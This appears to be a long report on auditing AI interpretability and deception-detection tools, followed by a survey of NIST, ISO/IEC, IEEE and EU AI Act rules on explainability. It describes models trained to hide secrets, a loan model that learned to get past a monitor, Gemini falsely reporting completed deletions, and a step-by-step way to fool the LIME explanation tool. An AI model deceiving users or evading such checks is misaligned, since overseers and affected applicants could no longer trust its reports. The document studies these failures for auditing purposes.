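In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set the narrower task of discovering a fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, saw a single question and answer along with the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret.

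On direct questions about the secret, prefilling and having the model write the user's side of the conversation succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. No method recovered the secret word reliably. White-box tools usually improved on the conversation alone, but by less than the best black-box methods did. Showing the auditor individual words from the model's internal activity worked better than showing it descriptions of SAE features.

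As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same white-box tools to the original models, which had no secret, and gave the auditor that output instead. This output didn't help the auditor find the secret word or the user's gender, and sometimes misled it. It helped a little with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools' benefit therefore came mostly from something the training had put into the model. Heap and colleagues had shown the need for such a comparison when they found that SAE labels scored well on random networks.

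The experiment also suggests examining a model's activity while it is using its secret. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activity during the refusal may contain no trace of it. If the auditor asks the bank's model whether it uses postcode and finds nothing in its activity during the denial, that would mean little. Examining the activity while the model decides on an application would be more informative.

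### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Planting a behaviour usually involves intensive training on a single subject, which can leave traces that ordinary training does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured these traces in 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad habits. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of web pages unrelated to the planted subject, then calculated the difference in the models' internal activity. When they converted this difference into words, or added it to the model's activity to steer its answers, the planted subject often appeared. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced recipes.

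An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. They suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a subject weakly whatever the input, because every training example shares that subject. Removing the difference improved predictions on ordinary text for two of the three models they examined.

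A serious objection to good white-box results on planted behaviours is that the training can make the behaviour too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word models without unrelated data, and they later concluded that this made white-box tools "unrealistically effective" at finding the word. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. The same problem might partly explain AuditBench's results, since white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents about the behaviour and less on models trained on example conversations, half of which were ordinary.

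Researchers can plant behaviours in ways that are harder to find. When Minder and colleagues mixed the planted material with an equal amount of ordinary text, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the planted material. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

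The reply has merit, but making a planted behaviour harder to find does not make it resemble one that arose in ordinary training. Mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the planted facts less well, so the behaviour may be harder to find partly because it is weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches future frontier models, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A tool's success on one easy type of model is therefore weak evidence that it would find a fault the bank never intended.

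Failure on an easy type is more informative, but could still result from a flaw in the test. For example, AuditBench used SAEs made for the ordinary version of Llama, and these SAEs may have lacked features for behaviours planted later.

### How often deception probes are wrong

A deception probe scores how likely a model's reply is to be deceptive. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on simple factual statements. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell the two cases apart.

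Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that that probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, where guessing would score 0.5. It also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. On one dataset, in which the model lied about its own identity or abilities to convince someone, the probe reached 0.984. On another, about known facts, it reached only 0.374, meaning it usually scored honest replies higher than dishonest ones. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation between probes. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

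They also trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A vendor could therefore truthfully report near-perfect results for a probe trained and tested on only one kind of deception.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, helps researchers check for this by labelling replies from several language models as honest or as lies, in six scenarios. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to train probes on instructed lies, where a model gives a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. The paper then tests the probes on other kinds of lie, such as claiming not to know an answer when the user has announced a harmful purpose. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) separately tests invented facts, omissions and exaggerations. The bank's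 model could easily mislead by omission, so a probe tested only on false statements would be a poor choice for auditing it.

Some of the probes' failures look repairable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that changes in writing style could make a probe fail, but training on more varied styles restored its AUROC to about 0.98 on styles it hadn't seen. Failures on role-play may be harder to fix. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 replies from models playing characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character.

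An AUROC also doesn't show how many cases a probe catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report this number in *AgentDecept* for deception that nobody planted. They gave nine models everyday tasks, such as sorting email or returning purchases, and added pressures such as a broken tool or a conflicting order. An AI judge then compared each model's report with a record of what the model had done. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of searches, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible email thread. Among the cases it could decide, the judge found deception in about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none for Claude Opus 5.

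Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows what it caught at three settings. The last column assumes a task of 16 turns, the average in the benchmark, and treats false alarms on different turns as independent.

| False alarms per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | About 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | About 28% |
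| 5% | 100% | About 56% |

If 50 of 1,000 runs contained false claims, the middle setting would catch about 28 of them and also flag about 262 honest runs, so only about one in ten flagged runs would contain a false claim. The catch rates are rough because they come from only 37 deceptive runs.

Gemini wrote the reports, but Zhang and colleagues replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and used the probe to read that model's activity. The result shows that a second model's activity can help reveal false claims in a transcript, which could be useful to an auditor without access to the original model. It provides no evidence about what was happening inside Gemini.

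### Whether the labels are right

All these error rates depend on replies being correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind's Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that reliable labels don't yet exist for strategic deception, the kind that worries safety researchers most. In strategic deception, a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling a reply as strategic requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

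One example from Smith and colleagues is a loan model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that the model might have been planning to conceal its reasons or just have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. The summaries could look the same in both cases, but a probe for deceptive intent should respond only to the planning.

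Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. In one test from MASK, a widely used honesty dataset, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied by describing its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Natarajan and colleagues' probe scored 0.374 on part of MASK, so doubtful labels may account for some of that failure.

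A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. A test that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be mislabelling a sincere answer.

Planting a belief doesn't avoid these problems, because researchers still have to check that the model holds it. Training shapes what a model does, which may be only a reflex, and a model trained never to reveal a belief is harder to check. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney and Africa (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that existing models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say. This makes both good and bad results on those models hard to interpret.

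Cooney and Africa built 13 new models, verified the models' hidden beliefs in their chains of thought, and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. On a separate set of instructed lies, detectors worked better on more capable models, but Cooney and Africa still concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their checks answer part of Smith and colleagues' argument. But relying on chains of thought is a limitation, because a detector could learn to recognise deceptive plans that a model writes out and still miss those it doesn't.

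Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether deception probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes fail. They suggest that specific, observable misbehaviour may be easier to detect. An auditor of the loan model could change an applicant's nationality, leave everything else the same, and see whether the summary becomes harsher. That would expose the discrimination, but it would not show whether the model was being strategically deceptive about it.

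## What have NIST and ISO/IEC said about interpretability?

A technical standard could settle the dispute between the bank and its auditor over which of these tests should count, by specifying a test and a pass mark that neither of them chose. The auditor would probably look first to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement institute that also writes voluntary guidance on AI. The other obvious source is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both have published documents on explainability, but these mostly define terms and describe methods, and leave the choice of test to the user.

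### NIST's principle of explanation accuracy

In the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed four principles for AI systems that are intended or required to be explainable, but accepted that some AI systems need no explanations.

| Principle | What it asks of the system | What it would mean for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for outputs or processes | Every refusal comes with reasons |
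| Meaningful | Make explanations understandable to their intended audience | The applicant can follow the reasons |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect the reason for the output, or the system's process | The reasons given are the ones that led to the refusal |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only as designed and with enough confidence | The model declines to score a type of loan it wasn't built for |

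NIST's explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with a reason that is false or unintelligible. The meaningful principle adds only that people should understand the reason. The explanation accuracy principle requires the reason to be true, and it is the closest of NIST's principles to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the decision itself, for which standard measures already existed. For explanations, they wrote, researchers were still "in the process of developing performance metrics".

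They also decided that the principle should allow those metrics to vary, because audiences need different amounts of detail. Their example is a neuroscience professor who explains a finding fully to a colleague, more simply to a student and differently again to friends and parents. The simpler versions leave things out without being wrong. This justifies varying the length of an explanation better than it justifies varying the test. An auditor can check four short reasons as strictly as forty, both for whether each is true and for whether they leave out anything important. If the bank may choose the metric as well as the level of detail, it can pick a metric that suits its tool, and Yeh and colleagues had already shown how much that choice can affect the result.

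The bank could also satisfy the principle without giving the reason for an output, because an explanation can instead be accurate about the system's process. Phillips and colleagues define "process" broadly enough to include the system's design, its documentation and information about its data. "We trained the model on ten years of repayment records" could be an accurate explanation of the process, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about postcode.

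The report's section on evaluating explanation accuracy reviews about a dozen studies, including ROAR, infidelity and the randomisation checks. NIST does not choose among them or advise what to do when they disagree. That was probably wise in 2021. Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem about attribution scores a year later, and a rule requiring deletion or ROAR would have made the faults of the chosen test part of the standard. But NIST could have asked testers to report the replacement values, the baseline and the worst cases, which would have been useful whichever test they ran.

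One approach in the review treats the model's own outputs as the right answers and checks whether the explanation predicts them. Elsewhere in the report, Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that this is not enough, since an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people. They also describe how a developer can deceive an explanation tool on purpose. LIME, for example, works by asking the model about slightly altered copies of an application. A dishonest lender could exploit this as follows:

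1. Build a detector that recognises LIME's altered copies, which tend to look different from real applications.
2. Send real applications to a model that uses postcode.
3. Send suspected copies to a harmless model that looks only at missed payments.
4. Let the auditor run LIME, which now reports that missed payments drive the decisions.

The tool would be working as designed, and its explanation would accurately describe the harmless model. A test of explanation accuracy therefore has to account for who controls the model. The auditor could reduce the risk by examining the code that handles applications, or by using queries that the system can't distinguish from real ones.

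Phillips and colleagues had more tests to review for the meaningful principle. Several measure whether people can predict a model's output, either for a new case or after a stated change to an old one. In one study, people predicted a model better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them. NIST counts these prediction tests as tests of understanding, whereas other researchers use similar tests to judge whether a written explanation is faithful. Both uses are legitimate, but if readers of the bank's explanation mispredict its decisions, the explanation may be false or the readers may have misunderstood it.

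The report also compares machines with people, whose explanations of their own judgements it calls "largely unreliable". The bank might argue that its tool only has to explain decisions as accurately as a loan officer would. Phillips and colleagues do not settle whether machines should meet a higher standard, though they suggest that human performance could help researchers set benchmarks. The comparison matters less for an audit than it seems to, because the auditor would look for other evidence whether an unreliable explanation came from the tool or from a loan officer.

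### Two meanings of "interpretability"

Another NIST report from 2021, David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that explainability and interpretability are different requirements. Explaining an output means accurately describing the mechanism that led to it, often to help improve the system. Interpreting it means relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. If the bank's model gives an applicant a 14% risk of default, an explanation would describe how the model reached 14%. An interpretation might be that 14% is well above the bank's limit, so the loan is a bad risk.

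NIST kept the distinction between explainability and interpretability in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. In the framework, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose. NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models and to interpret the outputs in context, but it doesn't prescribe a test for whether the explanation is right.

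Machine-learning researchers often use the two words in almost the opposite way from NIST. They normally call looking for circuits or training SAEs "interpretability", though this work concerns mechanisms and so belongs under NIST's "explainability". ISO/IEC use "explainability" for both. If a contract requires an "interpretable" credit model, the requirement could therefore be for an account of the model's internal workings or just for a clear statement of what its score means. The auditor should make sure that the contract defines the term.

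### What NIST published next

Phillips and colleagues presented their principles as a roadmap for later measurement work, since measurement is NIST's job. NIST's *AI Research* (2020), the web page for its explainability team, described plans for measurement methods, best practices and ultimately "a metrologist's guide to AI systems". The page still describes the guide as planned, but now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it. The notice doesn't prove that NIST has dropped the work, but its newer documents on evaluation mostly cover other subjects.

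In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, which covers tests of language models that a computer can run and mark. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators first document what they want to measure and how people will use the results. It also cautions that automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Developers of interpretability benchmarks could follow the same advice. Automatic marking suits InterpBench, where the right circuit is known, but not an exercise in which human auditors have to make sense of a tool's output.

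AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* summarised in February, has more to offer, although it is also about models' performance. (Its "explanatory statistics" describe such things as how hard each benchmark question is, not why a model gave an answer.) It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse:

Benchmark accuracy = performance on the particular questions in the benchmark

Generalised accuracy = performance on the wider population of similar questions

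An estimate of generalised accuracy is less certain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The same applies to tests of interpretability tools. AuditBench includes more than 11,000 audits but only 14 hidden behaviours. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool finds a behaviour in 50% of audits on average, and that its success rate varies across the 14 behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The standard error for behaviours in general is 35 / √14, or about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Thousands more audits of the same 14 behaviours would hardly narrow this interval.

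NIST's statistical models also separate variation in the answers to a single question from variation between questions. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about logical fallacies. They answered any given question about tables more consistently than one about logical fallacies, but their results varied more between the table questions.

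For an audit tool, the same difference would determine whether repeating an audit helps. Two tools might each find an average of 80% of ten planted behaviours. One always finds the same eight and misses the other two, while the other finds each of the ten in 80% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, running the second tool three times reduces its chance of missing any given behaviour to 0.2³, or 0.8%, whereas rerunning the first tool finds nothing new. The two tools would rate the same under a standard that required only an average success rate.

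*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three NIST workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Explanation accuracy has no category of its own. The closest is human factors, which includes whether a system is transparent to people. The report also lists identifying deceptive behaviour among the challenges. It found that best practices, validated methods and shared terms for monitoring were all at an early stage, so interpretability is not the only part of AI evaluation that lacks them.

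NIST also launched a testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. Although AITE grades models' work in these areas, test data that developers haven't seen would be just as valuable for testing interpretability tools, which is why MIB keeps a private test set.

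In August, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft framework for designing assessments of any kind of AI system. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Under the framework, an organisation starts with its own objectives and chooses "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The bank could choose to measure explanation accuracy, but the framework doesn't require it, and the bank would still have to find a test for it.

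A separate NIST project might eventually lead to an international standard. In 2025, NIST outlined a "zero draft", an early text that a US committee could propose to the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. The draft would provide a framework for designing tests, and NIST intends it to fit with ISO/IEC's existing and future standards on AI testing. NIST did not expect the draft to prescribe particular testing methods, because they were changing quickly. Once NIST hands over the text, it will have no more say than any other contributor.

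The NIST centre that produces the 800-series documents has few resources to spare for work on explanations. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre still writes guidance, though. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another of the centre's drafts for comment. "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" usually means how much a system improves what people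 can do.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The US government has asked for interpretability research more directly than for interpretability standards. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology programme to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead the programme, working with NIST's AI centre and the National Science Foundation.

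The resulting programme, AI Forge, published its research agenda in June 2026. It followed a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. NSF counts 15 research challenges in the agenda, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) devotes five of them to interpretability:

| Challenge | What DARPA wants researchers to develop |
|---|---|
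| Causal interpretability | Testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress |
| Long-run failures | Ways to trace a failure to an earlier step without access to the model's internals |
| Automation | Systems that produce explanations for different users and keep checking them |
| AI agents | Ways to trace an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools |
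| Scientific discovery | Ways to evaluate AI-generated science, including tests of the evaluators |

The agenda addresses several problems an auditor would face. DARPA objects that many current methods offer only correlations, and calls for rigorous benchmarks to measure how well interpretability methods work. It warns that automating explanations could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. For scientific discovery, it asks whether automated judges are reliable. That question also matters for interpretability, because language models grade many of its tests.

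But a research agenda doesn't set requirements for passing an audit. AI Forge is a call for project proposals from university teams, and its benchmarks are meant for military and intelligence work. A method that helps an operator anticipate a failing drone might need quite different error rates from one that supports a claim about lending. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, which suits research but would make it an unstable basis for certificates. The programme is also new, so any tests it produces will come later. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, a page that explains how to take part, lists the first round of proposals as closed and the schedule for the next as forthcoming.

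### What an ISO/IEC document can require

A vendor might tell the bank that its tool "follows the ISO standard on explainability". How much this means depends on the type of document and on the wording inside it. ISO and IEC publish three types that matter here:

| Type | When they use it | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | National members have reached agreement through a formal vote | Yes |
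| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard isn't yet possible | Yes |
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to share information, such as a survey of current practice | No |

Within a document, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. For example, a developer could fail to meet the requirement that "the tool shall be tested on models that are known to use postcode". If the sentence used "should", the developer could give a reason for not running the test. "Developers can test the tool on such models" would only describe an option. All three types of document are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

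ISO/IEC's Technical Specification TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches and methods for explainability and provides guidance on using them. The guidance isn't written as a list of conditions for a tool to pass or fail. The introduction offers a taxonomy and a list of approaches that organisations can use to meet regulatory requirements, but those requirements would have to come from elsewhere.

ISO/IEC identify the document as a Technical Specification, but its catalogue entry gives its stage as "International Standard published", a label that goes with the stage code. The entry lists the September 2025 text as the first edition. ISO's rules call for a committee to review a Technical Specification within three years, so this one is due for review by September 2028. The committee could then keep it, revise it, withdraw it or begin turning it into a full standard.

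### Explanations that need not be faithful

Under TS 6254, an AI system is explainable if it lets a particular audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. This sounds like a demand for faithfulness until one looks up "reasons", which can be either rationales or justifications. The definitions build on one another:

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A circumstance that can lead to a decision | Living in Eastfield |
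| Rationale | The information on which the decision was based, identifying causes that affected it | "The model refused her because of her address and her missed payments" |
| Justification | Information that is sufficient to choose the decision | "Three missed payments are enough for a refusal" |
| Explanation | A rationale or a justification, expressed in a way that people can understand | Either of the last two |

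ISO/IEC specify that a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". A bank could therefore justify a refusal without mentioning postcode, even if the refusal depended on it, and the justification would still count as an explanation. A faithful explanation has to give a true rationale for the decision.

Under these definitions, a contract that asks only for "an explanation" would be dangerous. The auditor could instead request the rationale for each decision, as TS 6254 defines it, and refuse a justification in its place. The bank would then be making a claim about what affected the model, and the auditor could test that claim.

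The specification also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. The definition doesn't include a formula, but the simplest one would be

Behavioural accuracy = (decisions that the explanation predicts correctly) / (all decisions tested)

Suppose the bank explains that its model refuses everyone with at least three missed payments and approves everyone else. On 1,000 applications, this rule matches the model's decision 970 times, so its behavioural accuracy is 97%. In the other 30 cases, the model might have refused people from Eastfield with clean records. The explanation would then omit what the auditor was looking for, despite its high score. Even a score of 100% would not establish that the model follows the rule, because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, several different mechanisms can produce the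 same outputs.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that faithfulness doesn't always come first. In their clause on stakeholders' objectives, they note that a developer benefits from an account of the system's inner workings, while a loan applicant may want to know what they can change. For the applicant, an explanation can favour "comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". Advice to pay down a card balance may well be more useful to an applicant than a list of neurons. But a US lender could sacrifice little faithfulness in a refusal notice, which has to give accurate reasons. An auditor shouldn't accept an explanation designed for applicants as evidence about the model.

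### Auditors, evaluation and completeness in TS 6254

The specification does treat auditors' needs as distinct, with separate clauses for AI evaluators, AI auditors and regulators in its contents list, which ISO/IEC publish in a free preview. These clauses are short. The one for auditors begins on the same page as clauses for seven other roles, so it can't be a detailed audit procedure.

The clauses on verification and validation separate two activities that vendors easily conflate. The first, under the heading "Evaluation of the explainability component", is evaluating the part of the system that provides explanations. The second is using explainability to help evaluate the whole system. The bank would check whether its tool correctly reports the use of postcode before using it to look for problems in the credit model, because an unchecked tool can't provide much evidence about the model.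 InterpBench is an example of the first activity, and AuditBench is closer to the second.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 contains about two pages on evaluating the explainability component and a clause of about 24 pages on the methods themselves. That clause covers empirical analysis (including ablation), explanations added after training, models that people can understand directly, and systems that produce a rationale along with their answer. This balance reflects the field, which has produced many more methods than ways of validating them. It also makes TS 6254 more useful for choosing a tool than for deciding whether to trust its explanations.

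Completeness appears among the "properties of explanation needs", together with the audience's expertise and the scope and depth of the information, which ties it to what someone needs to know. The auditor needs to know that no route from postcode to the decision is missing from the explanation. This is an extremely demanding need, and the auditor would have to state it at the start.

TS 6254 has an annex of about four pages on concerns and limitations, and the overview makes the discussion of stakeholders' objectives subject to that annex. ISO/IEC label the annex "informative", meaning that it sets no requirements. A vendor that advertises its use of TS 6254 should be able to say which of these limitations apply to its tool, but the annex does not require it to.

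### Related ISO/IEC and IEEE documents

The best-known certifiable AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an International Standard published in 2023. Independent bodies already certify organisations against it. Its requirements are for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. Transparency and explainability appear in an informative list of objectives that an organisation might adopt. A certificate could give the auditor some confidence that the bank assigns responsibility for its models and keeps records about them, but it would not be evidence that a particular explanation is true.

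ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) concerns transparency and provides a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. TS 6254 deliberately excludes transparency from its concept of explainability. For example, the bank could be transparent by disclosing that its model receives postcode as an input, without explaining whether postcode affected anyone's application. The disclosure would still help the auditor know which input to test.

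The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems. It includes a Technical Specification that gives an overview and builds on established software testing standards. The bank can use such standards to plan tests, choose cases and record results. But testing the credit model's decisions does not test explanations of those decisions. To apply the same procedures to an interpretability tool, the bank would need cases where it already knew the correct explanation.

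The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, published IEEE 2894, a guide to an architecture for explainable AI, in 2024. It covers types of method, where they apply and how to evaluate their performance. IEEE uses "guide" for documents that suggest approaches and "standard" for those that contain mandatory requirements. IEEE 2894 therefore gives developers options, as TS 6254 does, and an auditor couldn't fail a tool merely because its developers chose a different approach.

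### What an auditor can and cannot cite

Taken together, the documents give the auditor a good deal of language and very little to enforce:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Specified | ISO/IEC's definitions of explainability, rationale, justification and behavioural accuracy; the requirements for managing AI in ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Described or recommended | NIST's principle of explanation accuracy and its review of tests; the methods, evaluation and limitations in TS 6254; the architecture in IEEE 2894 |
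| Not in the published scope or summary of any of them | A compulsory test of faithfulness, a minimum score, a set of reference models, a maximum error rate, or a rule for when tests conflict |

The bank could truthfully report that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, consulted TS 6254 when it chose its tool, and supports NIST's four principles, even if the tool misses postcode half the time. If the auditor wants a requirement that the tool could fail, the bank and the auditor will have to write one into their contract, unless a law already sets one.

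## What do European law and standards ask for?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a bank that uses such a model to lend in the EU will have to ensure that it meets requirements on transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Several articles concern explanations, but none sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, and most of the relevant ones are still drafts.

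### The AI Act's wording on explanations

The Act gives different duties to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A bank that buys its credit model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

| Provision | Who has to act | What it requires | Measurable requirement for explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output | No |
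| Article 14 | Provider | A system whose human overseers can correctly interpret its output | No, though "correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong |
| Article 15(2) | Commission | Encouragement of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness | No, though it could lead to one |
| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation to a person whom a decision harms | No |

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, a German engineering association. VDE describes the article as requiring clear explanations, and Seth and Sankarapu take it to mean that high-risk systems must be interpretable. Both readings go further than the text, which concerns the output and not the mechanism behind it. In NIST's terms, Article 13 calls for interpretation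 more than explanation. The bank might satisfy it by telling loan officers that a 14% risk of default is above its limit, how reliable that figure is and when not to rely on it.

Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability can leave this out. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that the draft Act neither required explainability techniques nor banned black-box models, partly because the techniques still had serious limitations.

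Article 14 comes closer to requiring faithfulness. The people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. Suppose the bank's tool attributes a refusal to missed payments when the applicant's address caused it. A loan officer who relies on the tool will misinterpret the output, and an auditor could reasonably argue that the system falls short of Article 14. But the Act doesn't define a correct interpretation or set an error rate, and it requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The provider's technical documentation must also include an assessment of what deployers need to interpret the outputs. An auditor can ask to see this assessment, though the Act doesn't require it to include evidence that the tool works.

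Of these provisions, only Article 15(2) is about measurement. It requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others, to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Accuracy refers to the system's outputs, so a benchmark could show that the bank's system predicts defaults well without testing its explanations. The phrase about other metrics might cover faithfulness if the Commission read it that way. The Commission only has to encourage this work "as appropriate", and it has no deadline for doing so.

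### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

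The bank could reply that its model predicted a 14% risk of default, that a loan officer reviewed the case, and that missed payments and a high card balance were the main reasons. That would be useful to the applicant. But "clear and meaningful" describes how well the applicant can understand the explanation, and people can also understand a plausible explanation that is false. A court might well decide that a false explanation cannot be meaningful, but the article doesn't say how to check whether an explanation is true. Even a true account of the main elements could omit a smaller effect of postcode.

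The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may already give the applicant a stronger right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide a right to an explanation. In Austria, a customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

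That suggestion fits the auditor's most direct test, rescoring the application with a different postcode. The words "actually applied" also come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act, although the court did not say how accurate an explanation has to be. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The right covers only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. The same court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

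### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests to support a law. The process has six steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies.
2. A technical committee writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry.
4. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
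5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
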